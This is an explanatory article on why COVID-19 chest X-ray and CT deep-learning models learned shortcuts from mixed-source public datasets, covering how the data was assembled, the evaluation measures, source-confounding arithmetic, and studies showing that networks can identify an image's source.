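# Shortcut failures of COVID-19 chest X-ray and CT detection models

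## What were COVID-19 imaging models meant to do, and what is a shortcut?

COVID-19 imaging models are neural networks that take a chest X-ray or CT scan and estimate whether the patient has COVID-19. CT, or computed tomography, combines X-ray measurements from many angles into cross-sectional images of the body. Research groups described hundreds of these models in 2020 and 2021, often reporting accuracies above 90%. When other researchers tested such models on images from hospitals that hadn't supplied training data, they often performed much worse. The usual explanation is that the networks had learned to recognise signs of where an image came from instead of signs of the disease. Machine-learning researchers call such misleading signs shortcuts.

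### Why researchers turned to imaging

The reference test for COVID-19 is RT-PCR, which detects the virus's RNA in a swab from the nose or throat. In early 2020 hospitals could not get enough of these tests. That April the Fleischner Society, an international body of chest-imaging specialists, published a consensus statement, *The Role of Chest Imaging in Patient Management during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Rubin, Ryerson and colleagues, 2020). It describes shortages of swab kits, laboratory supplies and testing equipment. It also gives the test's sensitivity in early reports from Wuhan as 37% to 71%, so in the worst of those reports more than six in ten infected patients tested negative. The test's chemistry was sound, but much depended on how staff took and handled the swab and how far the infection had advanced. Results took 6 to 9 hours, according to *The role of artificial intelligence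 in plain chest radiographs interpretation*. Partly because of this wait, some emergency departments in northern Italy triaged suspected patients by X-ray first, according to *Baseline chest X-ray in coronavirus disease 19 (COVID-19) patients*.

Most hospitals already had X-ray machines. An X-ray is quick and cheap, and staff can wheel a portable unit into an isolation room, which spares them moving an infectious patient through the building and then disinfecting a CT scanner. Wang, Lin and Wong (2020) gave these reasons for choosing X-ray over CT in *COVID-Net*, one of the first openly available networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They saw a shortage of expert radiologists to read the images, in which the signs can be subtle, and intended the software to fill that gap.

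DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, name two clinical uses for such software: guiding care where RT-PCR tests had run out, and clarifying cases where doctors suspected a false negative. In either case, the patient has a cough, a fever or trouble breathing. To be useful, the software must therefore distinguish COVID-19 from the other illnesses that bring people to the emergency department, which is much harder than telling COVID-19 patients from healthy people.

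### What COVID-19 looks like, and when it cannot be seen

The typical early sign on CT is ground-glass opacity, a hazy patch through which the lung's blood vessels remain visible. The patches usually appear in both lungs, near the outer surface. At a more severe stage, fine lines can cross the haze, a pattern radiologists call crazy paving. Denser areas, called consolidation, may develop after several days. X-rays show the same changes in less detail. *COVID-19 Associated Pneumonia*, a review of imaging findings, lists haze and consolidation, mostly on both sides and towards the bottom and edges of the lungs.

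These findings are not specific to COVID-19. The opacities mainly reflect damage to the air sacs and the lung's repair response, as the evidence review *Coronavirus Disease-19* explains, and other causes of lung injury produce both. Consolidation of an entire lobe, swollen lymph nodes or a large collection of fluid around the lung suggests a bacterial infection, heart failure or a complication on top of COVID-19. Other viral pneumonias are harder to distinguish from COVID-19. Gunraj, Wang and Wong (2020), in *COVIDNet-CT*, gave this overlap as their reason for building a network for CT.

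An infected patient's X-ray can also look normal. Ground-glass opacity may be too faint to show on an X-ray, and the diaphragm or heart can hide it when it is low in the lungs or behind the heart. *Diagnostic value and key features of computed tomography in Coronavirus Disease 2019* cites a series of five patients who had both examinations, two of whom had a normal X-ray and ground-glass opacity on a CT scan the same day. *Diagnostic imaging in COVID-19 pneumonia* summarises a series of 64 patients by Wong and colleagues, in which 51 had an abnormal X-ray at some point in their illness and the findings peaked 10 to 12 days after symptoms began. The first X-ray had a sensitivity of 69% in that series, according to *Diagnostic Value of Imaging Modalities for COVID-19*. Even CT can miss early infection, because the pneumonia may not have started. One study found normal scans in 56% of patients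 during the first three days of symptoms.

That last figure comes from advice that the European Society of Radiology and the European Society of Thoracic Imaging issued in April 2020. In *COVID-19 patients and the radiology department*, Revel, Parkar and colleagues (2020) told radiologists not to use chest X-ray as the first-line technique, because it is insensitive to ground-glass opacity, and to reserve it for following up intensive-care patients too fragile to take to a CT scanner. They also advised against using CT to screen people with mild or no symptoms, and said that a final diagnosis needs a positive RT-PCR.

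Guidance on chest imaging for COVID-19 varied. The British Society of Thoracic Imaging treated X-ray as a key decision tool, and a review for radiographers by Stogiannos, Fotopoulos and colleagues (2020), *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) in the radiology department*, called it the first-line imaging tool. The World Health Organization suggested not using imaging for diagnosis when RT-PCR results were available promptly, but using it when the test was unavailable, delayed, or negative despite strong clinical suspicion, as Radiology Business reported in *World Health Organization urges against using chest imaging to diagnose COVID-19*. By late 2021, according to *The role of chest imaging in the diagnosis, management, and monitoring*, several societies had come to support using X-ray with RT-PCR instead of CT.

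The bodies disagree partly because they had different patients in mind. Rubin and colleagues contrast Wuhan, where the authorities urged people to come in early and X-ray had little value, with New York, where people stayed at home until they were very ill and their X-rays were often abnormal on arrival. Wang and colleagues cite this statement in support of X-ray triage but use only the New York half of the comparison. The sensitivity of an X-ray reader, human or machine, depends heavily on how sick the patients in the sample are, because a mildly ill patient's X-ray may show nothing abnormal.

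### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a function that turns the pixel values of an image into a probability for each possible label, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers supply images with the correct labels, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit those labels, without anyone writing rules about opacities or lungs.

DeGrave and colleagues followed the usual method of 2020. They first trained DenseNet-121, a standard network design, on ImageNet, a large database of ordinary photographs. This pre-training teaches the network to detect basic features such as edges, textures and shapes, which helps when only hundreds of X-rays of the new disease are available. They then replaced the final layer, which had 1,000 outputs for the photographic categories, with one that had 15, for COVID-19 and 14 other chest findings. Finally, they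 retrained the whole network on X-rays, 16 images at a time, for 30 passes through the data.

At each training step, the algorithm computes a penalty from p, the probability of COVID-19 that the network gives an image. The penalty is −log p if the image is labeled positive and −log(1 − p) if it is labeled negative. For a positive image, the penalty is about 0.11 when p = 0.9 and about 2.3 when p = 0.1. The algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Because the penalty depends only on the label and the network's output, the network can lower it by using any pattern of pixels that helps predict the label, whether that pattern is in the lungs or in a corner of the image.

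### How researchers score it

Researchers hold back some labelled images from training and compare the network's answers on them with the labels. Four counts are enough for the basic measures. The ones below come from human readers: *Diagnostic accuracy of initial chest radiograph compared to SARS-CoV-2 PCR* covers 344 patients who had an X-ray and a PCR test within three days of each other. (The table in the paper prints the 49 and the 54 in each other's places; the totals in its text settle where they belong.)

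| | PCR positive | PCR negative |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray read as classic or probable COVID-19 | 83 | 49 |
| X-ray read as anything else | 54 | 158 |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers often call recall, is the share of infected patients who get a positive reading, here 83 of 137, or 61%. Specificity is the share of uninfected patients who get a negative reading, here 158 of 207, or 76%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of positive readings that are correct, here 83 of 132, or 63%.

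Precision depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. In this sample, 40% had it. Among 1,000 patients of whom 50 are infected, the same readers would catch about 30 cases and raise about 225 false alarms, so precision would drop to roughly 12%. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, can also mislead when the disease is rare. COVIDx, the collection behind COVID-Net, held 358 COVID-19 images among 13,975, so a program that never diagnosed COVID-19 would be right about whether the disease was present in 97% of them.

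All of these measures also depend on a threshold, the probability above which the output counts as positive. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

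The source of the test images matters just as much. An internal test uses held-out images from the same hospitals, repositories or publications as the training data. An external test uses images from sources that were not used in training. The external test matches the situation of a hospital considering buying a model, because the model was not trained on that hospital's images.

### The claims of 2020

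Wang and colleagues released COVID-Net in March 2020 and reported 93.3% accuracy in classifying X-rays as normal, other pneumonia or COVID-19. Its sensitivity for COVID-19 was 91.0% and its precision 98.9%. An earlier version had reached 92.4% accuracy and 80% sensitivity, according to the survey *COVID-19 Control by Computer Vision Approaches*. Other groups reported similar results. *Evaluation of deep learning-based approaches for COVID-19 classification* cites 98% accuracy for a pre-trained ResNet50, another standard network, on images from 50 COVID-19 patients and 50 healthy patients, and 94.72% for a smaller network, MobileNetV2, on 1,442 X-rays that included 224 COVID-19 cases. In 2022, Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen wrote in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* that reported accuracies and sensitivities were often well over 90%.

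COVID-Net's percentages are consistent with a test set of 100 images per class, which would mean it found 91 of the 100 COVID-19 images and raised one false alarm among the other 200, a specificity of 99.5%. The human readers in the table scored 61% and 76%. They saw different patients, so the comparison is loose, and much of the gap in sensitivity could be explained if COVID-Net's sample contained severely ill people. The single false alarm is harder to explain by severity, because half of those 200 images showed other pneumonias, which radiologists find hard to tell from COVID-19. Either the network detected a difference in the lungs that specialists cannot see, or it relied on something else in the images.

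Wang and colleagues called the system "by no means a production-ready solution". They also recognized that a model could reach the right answer for the wrong reason, and they checked example images with a method that marks the regions that influenced a decision. They concluded that COVID-Net relied mainly on the lungs. But their test images came from the same pool of five public repositories as the training images, so the 93.3% comes from an internal test.

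### What a shortcut is

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. To demonstrate this, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes.

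Nothing in the training pictures showed that this was wrong. Geirhos and colleagues note that at least three rules solve the task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also work on held-out pictures of the same kind, so only a test on pictures that differ systematically from the training set can distinguish them.

A shortcut differs from memorisation, the more familiar failure, because the ordinary internal test does not expose it. A network that has memorised its training images, say by storing some quirk of each patient's film, cannot use those quirks to classify new patients, so it fails on held-out images even from the same hospital. A shortcut is a real regularity of the whole collection, including the held-out images, so a model that relies on one can have an excellent score on the internal test. Adding more images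 of the same kind makes memorisation harder but does not prevent the shortcut, because the new images share the regularity.

Geirhos and colleagues recount a medical example from before the pandemic. A network detected pneumonia well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the film. Since some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others, the network could guess fairly well from the hospital alone whether a patient had pneumonia.

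Chest X-rays often carry a laterality token, a letter or marker that radiographers place on the film to show the patient's left or right side. Its style and position vary between hospitals. The token is unrelated to the state of the lungs, so it can predict COVID-19 only because of how the dataset was assembled.

Projection, the direction of the X-ray beam, is a less clear-cut example of a shortcut. Patients who can stand usually get a PA (posterior-anterior) image, taken with the beam passing from back to front. Those too ill to stand often get an AP (anterior-posterior) image, taken from front to back, in which the heart looks larger and the shoulders are positioned differently. Within a single hospital, AP projection may well correlate with COVID-19 because very ill patients are more likely to get AP images. But a patient confined to bed by heart failure also gets an AP image, and a model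 that relies on projection will tend to classify that patient as positive too.

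## Where did the chest X-ray training images come from?

Many of the early X-ray models were trained on COVID-19 images from a single collection on GitHub. Joseph Paul Cohen, of the Mila research institute in Montreal, and his colleagues built it from already public images. It held few X-rays of people without COVID-19, so developers took those from older hospital archives. As a result, the positive and negative images in their training sets came from different sources.

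### The GitHub collection

*COVID-19 Image Data Collection* (Cohen, Morrison and Dao, 2020) described the first version of the dataset. On 25 March 2020 it held 123 frontal chest X-rays, of which 100 showed COVID-19. Most of the others showed SARS or bacterial pneumonia. The images came from 20 medical papers and from websites where doctors publish instructive cases, including Radiopaedia, Figure 1 and the site of the Italian Society of Medical and Interventional Radiology. The team saved some images from web pages and extracted others from PDF files with the pdfimages program. For each image they recorded the details its source gave, such as the patient's age, the projection, the hospital and the number of days since symptoms began.

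Cohen, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in a longer paper also called *COVID-19 Image Data Collection*, explain that they used published images because many physicians would not share anonymised images even with the patient's consent, and because researchers needed separate approval from every hospital. The team hoped that developers would use the images to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonias, triage patients when tests ran short, and predict who would need intensive care or die.

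The collection kept growing, so papers that cite it did not all use the same training images. DeGrave's team counted 408 radiographs from 262 patients after excluding side views and images of patients lying down. By 18 September 2020, Cohen's team counted 679 frontal X-rays from 412 people in 26 countries, 468 of them labelled COVID-19. The share of COVID-19 images taken in the AP projection, which is typical of patients too ill to stand, rose from 24 of 100 in March to 277 of 468 (59%) in September.

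Cohen and colleagues called the collection "very biased and unbalanced" because of how it was built, and warned against treating it as an ordinary benchmark. They took 128 images of COVID-19 and 27 of other pneumonias, all from roughly the first eight days of illness, and trained simple classifiers on features from a network already trained on 88,079 older X-rays. To make the test harder, they held out one continent each time and made sure that no research group or website had supplied both training and test images. The best classifier averaged an AUC of 0.58, only slightly better than guessing. With 27 negatives the estimate is rough, and it doesn't prove that X-rays contain no usable signal. But it is far from the accuracies above 90% that other groups were reporting, and Cohen's team pointed out that most of those groups had taken their negatives from other datasets.

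### Where the negatives came from

The largest source was ChestX-ray14, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released in 2017. It contains 112,120 radiographs from 30,805 patients at one hospital, the NIH Clinical Center. Software assigned the labels by searching the radiologists' written reports for 14 findings, including pneumonia. The reports are not public. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues, 2020) reports that a radiologist who later checked images from the dataset could not confirm the listed finding in a substantial fraction of them.

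The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) chose about 30,000 of the NIH images, with extra cases of pneumonia, for a machine-learning competition on Kaggle. Radiologists marked areas of lung opacity using only the images, which gave the RSNA set better labels. But all the images still come from the NIH Clinical Center, so training on RSNA negatives and testing on other ChestX-ray14 images is not an external test.

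A third set, named after its first author, Daniel Kermany, holds more than 5,000 X-rays from a women's and children's hospital in Guangzhou, China. Two experts labelled each one as normal, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia. The patients were between one and five years old. In the GitHub collection, the youngest patient was 20 and the average age was 54 when Garcia Santa Cruz's team examined it in August 2020. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed 61 papers on COVID-19 imaging models in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*. They found that 16 of the papers used the Kermany images as controls, commonly without mentioning that the patients were children. Some papers credited the set to "Mooney", the user who had uploaded a copy to Kaggle.

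All three sets were released before the pandemic, so nobody in them can have had COVID-19 and their negative labels are unusually reliable. But the negative images are also older than the positive ones, so any change in equipment or practice between the two periods is correlated with the diagnosis.

The table below lists the main image collections used for training, largely as Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues describe them. The last column shows where the image files came from, because an X-ray copied from a journal article has been processed differently from one exported by a hospital.

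| Source | Class supplied | Patient age | Projection | Origin of the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub collection (Cohen) | COVID-19, some other pneumonias, very few normal | Adults, average 54 | PA, AP and AP lying down | Web pages and PDFs of publications |
| Figure 1 set | COVID-19, pneumonia, normal (48 patients) | Not a listed field | Recorded for some patients | Case-sharing website |
| Actualmed set | COVID-19, normal, inconclusive (215 patients) | Not a listed field | PA and AP, with COVID-19 commoner in AP | Digital X-rays from Spain |
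| ChestX-ray14 | Negatives with 14 findings or none | Recorded | PA and AP | Image archive of one US hospital |
| RSNA challenge | Pneumonia and normal | As in ChestX-ray14 | PA and AP | Selected from ChestX-ray14 |
| Kermany | Normal, bacterial and viral pneumonia | 1 to 5 years | AP | One hospital in Guangzhou |

### How compilers joined them

The simplest datasets combined COVID-positive images from Cohen's collection with negative images from ChestX-ray14. DeGrave's team rebuilt this combination to study it, and cited six earlier papers, including COVID-Net, that had paired an all-positive source with an all-negative one.

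In August 2020, COVIDx, the dataset used to train COVID-Net, drew its COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection, the Figure 1 and Actualmed datasets, and a Kaggle database described below. Its pneumonia and normal images came from RSNA. Its compilers published scripts to download and combine the sources, and added more sources in later versions. Dhont and colleagues examined version B8, which has two classes instead of three. All of its negative images came from RSNA, and all of its positive images came from five other repositories.

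The compilers could have avoided this complete separation. The Cohen, Figure 1 and Actualmed sets each contained some X-rays labelled as another pneumonia or as normal, which could have served as negatives from the same sources as the positives. There were too few to balance thousands of RSNA images, but including them would have broken the perfect match between source and diagnosis.

The Kaggle COVID-19 Radiography Database took its normal and viral-pneumonia images from Kermany's X-rays of children. Muhammad Chowdhury and colleagues compiled the database and described its contents in *Can AI help in screening Viral and COVID-19 pneumonia?* (2020). They took 134 COVID-19 X-rays from Cohen's collection and others from the Italian society's website. They then searched for images that Cohen's team had missed, and found 60 in 43 journal articles and 32 on Radiopaedia. The database gave only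 the source dataset for each image, so users could not tell from the files that the healthy patients were toddlers and young children.

The company V7 published a similar mixture, with COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection and all other images from Kermany's. Its annotators outlined the lungs and marked medical devices and arrows drawn by radiologists, so that developers could exclude them.

### What was lost on the way

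Hospitals store X-rays in DICOM format, which keeps the image together with technical information such as the scanner's manufacturer and the exposure settings. Journals and websites usually publish X-rays as JPEG or PNG files, which lose this information, and compression can also remove fine detail from the image. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that they had no control over what happened to an image between the hospital's archive and the PDF. They argued that the sign of disease must have survived, because otherwise the published image would have been useless to readers.

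That defence is reasonable for an individual image, but Roberts and colleagues warn that lost resolution becomes a serious concern when one class has lost more than the other. Without the DICOM record, a developer also can't check whether the model's predictions depend on the type of scanner. Converting all the images to one format does not restore what a journal's compression removed. The images in COVIDxB8, for instance, were PNG and JPEG files of different sizes, whatever their original format.

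The diagnoses were less certain than the labels suggest. Several of the public repositories accepted images from anyone, and Roberts and colleagues found no assurance that the cases in them were confirmed. For most of the positives in COVIDxB8, Dhont's team could not establish where the images came from or how the diagnosis was made. Cohen's collection is better documented, since the team read the clinical notes for mentions of a confirmed test, but its September 2020 figures list a positive RT-PCR for only 182 of 281 COVID-19 patients. A blank entry may mean that the original publication didn't report the test. The gap is widest for Western Europe, where only 5 of 49 patients have a recorded positive, but this looks more like incomplete records from one contributor than many wrong diagnoses.

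As Cohen and colleagues noted, doctors also tend to publish X-rays that are clear or interesting examples, so the researchers' collection does not reflect the patients who arrive at a hospital. Normal X-rays from infected people are of little use on a teaching website, so a model tested on published cases will appear more sensitive than it would be in an emergency department.

### Duplicates and Frankenstein datasets

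The collections overlapped because they drew on the same few websites and articles. COVIDx included Cohen's collection and the COVID-19 images from the Kaggle database, which contained images from Cohen's. The compilers removed images that shared a web address, but this misses duplicates when two collections included the same case from different places or described its source differently. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found a likely duplicate in COVIDx. Records 150 and COVID-00003a describe, in identical wording, a previously healthy 28-year-old man with a temperature of 39.1 °C and six days of fever.

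Duplicates matter most when one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set, because the model can then recognise an image it has already seen. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the training set. Several X-rays of the same patient cause a milder version of the problem. Cohen's collection had 468 COVID-19 images from 281 patients, and one of its contributors, Hannover Medical School, supplied 240 images from 71 patients. If a developer splits such images at random instead of by patient, many patients will have images in both sets.

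Roberts and colleagues coined the name "Frankenstein datasets" for datasets assembled from other datasets and redistributed under a new name. They describe one whose maker combined several existing datasets without realising that one of them already contained another, so the new dataset included some images twice.

The new name also hides the overlap from the next user, which can spoil the test that should reveal a shortcut. Kana and colleagues trained the model for their web-based diagnostic tool on the Cohen and Kermany images, then reported an external validation on the Kaggle COVID-19 Radiography Database. The review by Roberts and colleagues points out that this database already includes both training sets, so the model was tested on images from the same two sources. Of the 13 papers in the review that reported external validation, this was the only one with the fault. Most of the 61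 papers reviewed had not attempted external validation.

### Counting the usable datasets

Most reviewers had examined the models, but Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021) systematically reviewed the datasets in *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias* to find out how many public collections were documented well enough to judge.

They searched in two ways. They queried Google's search engine for datasets with the words "covid" and "x-ray", and they combed papers on PubMed, medRxiv and arXiv from January 2020 to March 2021 for the datasets that the authors had used. After merging the two lists, they removed every dataset that was not public or had no real COVID-19 cases. Four further rules dealt with documentation and structure. They excluded a dataset if it

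- consisted of images and nothing else;
- gave only the origin of the images, with no data about the patients;
- gathered case reports instead of following a common protocol for collecting patients;
- copied, modified or combined other datasets, which they called a "remix".

Nine of more than a hundred datasets remained. The team had also recorded which datasets 201 peer-reviewed journal papers used, and most of those datasets were not among the nine.

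The result depends heavily on the last two rules, which exclude case reports and remixes of other datasets. Cohen's collection has more patient data than many others, but it consists of case reports, and the team excluded these because nobody can say which patients such a collection represents. COVIDx and the Kaggle database are remixes. The team excluded remixes because each one inherits at least the risk of bias of its parts, and merging adds a new risk if the parts differ in diagnosis. The rules suit the question of whether a developer could find out how the patients had been selected, though they may seem strict for the first months of a pandemic, when little else was available. Passing them meant only that a dataset could be assessed, and the team then examined the nine that passed for bias.

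Other studies of the public collections reached similar conclusions. In *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* (2021), Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues reported significant bias in some of the datasets that combined pre-pandemic images with COVID-19 images. In *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images* (2023), Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues analysed 19 datasets and attributed careless mixing of sources to eagerness for early results.

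### Still in use in 2026

Larger collections from identified hospitals have been available since mid-2020, beginning with BIMCV-COVID19+ from the Valencia region of Spain. *Toward Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Pulmonary Disease Classification*, a pilot study from July 2026, still trains on Cohen's older collection: 668 radiographs from 408 patients, of which 478 show COVID-19 and 190 another pneumonia. These numbers are so close to those of September 2020 that the collection can hardly have grown in six years. One pilot study can't show how common the practice still is, but *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a more recent survey, warns against remixed datasets and classes from different sources, and adds that the problem is not confined to COVID-19.

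The 2026 study avoids the worst practices of 2020 studies. It takes both classes from the same collection, so it doesn't need pediatric X-rays or images from the NIH archive, and it keeps all of a patient's images on the same side of the split. It also states that its dataset is small, comes from mixed case reports and includes no healthy controls.

The collection itself is still imbalanced by region. In Cohen and colleagues' figures for September 2020, 91 of the 123 patients from Southern Europe and 49 of the 53 from Western Europe had COVID-19, compared with one of the 42 from Australia and New Zealand. A model that could tell a European X-ray from an Australian one could often predict the diagnosis from that alone. Splitting the data by patient doesn't prevent this, because both regions still appear in the training and test images.

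## Why does mixing sources reward a model for recognising the source?

When every positive image in the training data comes from one source and every negative image from another, a model can predict every label correctly by recognising the source. A model that looks only for disease can't match this, because some infected patients have normal X-rays and other illnesses cause the same opacities. Training therefore rewards recognising the source more than even the best possible detection of disease.

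Having several repositories per class does little to reduce the reward for recognising the source. All the negatives in COVIDxB8 came from RSNA, so a model needed only to tell RSNA images from the rest. DeGrave and colleagues call this arrangement near worst-case confounding because any systematic difference between the sources correlates perfectly with the diagnosis. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) also warns that a model can learn the non-clinical features of a source that supplies a whole class.

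### How the evidence adds up

A single mark of the source, such as a style of laterality token, is rarely perfect. Some images from the source lack it, and a few from elsewhere have something similar. To see how a model should weigh an imperfect mark M against a disease sign D, assume that the two are independent given the label. This means that among the positives, images with the sign carry the mark as often as images without it, and that the same holds among the negatives. Bayes' rule then gives

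log [P(Y=1 | D, M) / P(Y=0 | D, M)] = log [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)] + log [P(D | Y=1) / P(D | Y=0)] + log [P(M | Y=1) / P(M | Y=0)]

The left side is the log odds of disease, which is zero when the probability is 50% and positive when it is higher. On the right, the prior log odds depend only on how many images of each class the dataset holds. Each of the other terms is a log likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common an observation is among positives than among negatives. If the classes are balanced, the prior term is zero, so when the disease sign and the source mark point in opposite directions, the term with the larger magnitude determines which class is more likely, whether or not it has a medical meaning.

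Training pushes a neural network's output towards the answer this sum gives, even though the network doesn't calculate the sum explicitly. This happens because the average training penalty is lowest when the output equals the true probability in the training population. Weak marks also add up, so three independent marks that are each four times as common among positives together count as much as one mark that is 64 times as common.

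### An invented example

Suppose a hypothetical dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative images. Opacity appears in 70% of the positives and 20% of the negatives, while a source mark appears in 99% of the positives and 1% of the negatives. Using natural logarithms, visible opacity adds log(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 to the log odds that an image is positive, and its absence adds log(0.3/0.8) = −0.98. The mark adds log 99 = 4.60 when present and −4.60 when absent.

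| Opacity | Mark | Share of positives | Share of negatives | Log odds | Probability of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 69.3% | 0.2% | 5.85 | 99.7% |
| No | Yes | 29.7% | 0.8% | 3.61 | 97.4% |
| Yes | No | 0.7% | 19.8% | −3.34 | 3.4% |
| No | No | 0.3% | 79.2% | −5.58 | 0.4% |

The model classifies every image by the mark. It gives a patient with clear lungs and the mark a 97% probability of COVID-19, and a patient with opacity and no mark a 3% probability. It is right for 99% of images, with an AUC of about 0.995. Even if the mark were a much weaker predictor, it would still outweigh opacity in every case as long as it appeared in more than 78% of positives and fewer than 22% of negatives.

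The next table shows how the same model, with the same 50% threshold, performs on images from elsewhere. For comparison, a model that used only opacity would have an accuracy of 75% and an AUC of 0.75 in every row.

| Test images | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Mark as in training | 99% | 0.995 |
| No image carries the mark | 50% | 0.75 |
| Half of each class carries the mark | 50% | 0.625 |
| Marks exchanged: 1% of positives, 99% of negatives | 1% | 0.015 |

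Where no image carries the mark, the model classifies every patient as negative. Its AUC is still 0.75, because patients with opacity get a slightly higher score than patients without it (3.4% against 0.4%). A hospital with its own labelled images could lower the threshold and recover the 75% accuracy. Where the marks are exchanged, no threshold would work, because the model gives nearly all the healthy patients higher scores than the sick ones.

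The example favours the model by assuming that it has learned about opacity. With no information, the average training penalty is 0.693. Learning opacity alone would lower it to 0.561, and learning the mark alone would lower it to 0.056. Once the model uses the mark, adding opacity lowers the penalty by less than 0.006, compared with 0.13 without the mark. If the mark were perfect, using it would lower the penalty to zero, and training would give no reward for learning what the disease looks like. A real network may therefore do worse than 0.75 on unmarked images.

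### Why held-out images and bigger datasets do not help

The held-out images carry the same mark as the training images, just as the held-out stars and moons appeared in the same positions as the training ones. In the invented example, about 99% of the held-out positives and 1% of the held-out negatives would carry the mark, so a model that relied on it would also be about 99% accurate on the internal test, however often the developer repeated the split.

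More images from the same sources only make the misleading result more precise. The standard error of a 99% accuracy is about one percentage point with 100 test images and about a tenth of a point with 10,000. The mark's likelihood ratio stays at 99 however many images the developer adds, and a larger training set helps the network estimate that ratio more accurately.

Adding negatives from the positives' source, or positives from the negatives' source, would change the ratio. If both sources supplied both classes in equal proportions, the mark would be equally common in each class and its term in the sum would be zero. A small correction achieves little, though. Suppose the mark identifies the source perfectly, and a developer replaces complete separation with a mix in which 90% of positives and 10% of negatives come from the marked source. The mark's term is then log 9 = 2.20, which still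 outweighs opacity in every case. The few same-source negatives available for COVIDx would therefore not have made the source a poor predictor of class.

DeGrave and colleagues found that using a simpler model, which might be less able to pick up such marks, did not narrow the gap between internal and external performance. They tried replacing DenseNet-121 with AlexNet, an older and less capable design, and with a logistic regression on fixed features from a network trained on photographs. The result fits the calculation above, in which the reward for using the mark comes from the data, regardless of the network.

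### Can a network tell where an X-ray came from?

This assumes that networks can detect the source of a chest X-ray. Researchers have tested this by training networks to identify the hospital or dataset instead of the disease. If the collections looked alike, the networks would do no better than chance.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the source of the pneumonia example that Geirhos and colleagues recount. The study used X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. On held-out images, its network correctly identified the hospital system for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. *Improve Model Generalization and Robustness to Dataset Bias with Bias-regularized Learning* (2019) reported near-perfect results from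 a simple network.

Those X-rays still had their tokens and printed text. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, made the task harder. They took 100,000 frontal X-rays from each of four large collections: ChestX-ray14, CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and PadChest from Spain. They saved every image as a JPEG with the same compression and size, standardised its pixel values, and kept each patient's images on one side of the split. They then cropped each image to a rectangle around the lungs and covered two corners with black patches, since most markers are near the top corners. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. ResNet50 named the dataset with 99.28% accuracy. AlexNet scored 97.8% and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, scored 95.4%. (These two figures, and those below, are F1 scores, which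 combine sensitivity and precision and lie close to accuracy when the classes are equally large.)

Dack and Dai then degraded the cropped images to find out what the network was using. The network still scored 93.7% when the images were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, far too coarse for a radiologist, and 97.8% when they were cut into patches and shuffled. Even with all the pixels shuffled, which destroys every anatomical shape, it scored 62.5%, two and a half times the rate of guessing. When they randomly altered brightness and texture during training and blended images together, the score fell only to 96.0%. They concluded that pixel intensity and fine texture carry most of the information about the source.

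These properties extend across the whole image, including the lungs, so a network can rely on the lung area and still be recognising the source. The heat maps that Dack and Dai made of the cropped images mostly highlighted the lungs. Wang and colleagues had taken similar maps as a sign that COVID-Net relied on relevant parts of the image.

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, ran the test on the same four collections, using only PA images but leaving the printed text in. Their network identified the right source for 98.5% of images overall, though for only 90% of those from CheXpert. Because all the images were PA, differences in projection can't explain the result. Differences between patients might explain a little of it, since 63% of the PadChest patients in their sample were over 65, compared with 12% in ChestX-ray14.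 But age alone could not identify one of four datasets so reliably, and neither could disease, since all four contain the same main findings. Dack and Dai remark that the task would be trivial if each dataset held a different disease. The pooled COVID-19 datasets were built that way, which is why *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (2020) recommended reporting a source-detecting baseline beside results based on Cohen's collection.

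Training a network to name sources shows only that the marks are detectable. The best evidence that diagnostic models use them is still an experiment by Zech and colleagues. In their data, 34.2% of Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of NIH images were labelled as pneumonia, so ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the X-ray, gave an AUC of 0.861. A model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Much of the pooled score came from comparing patients in different hospitals, whom the model could rank by recognising the hospital.

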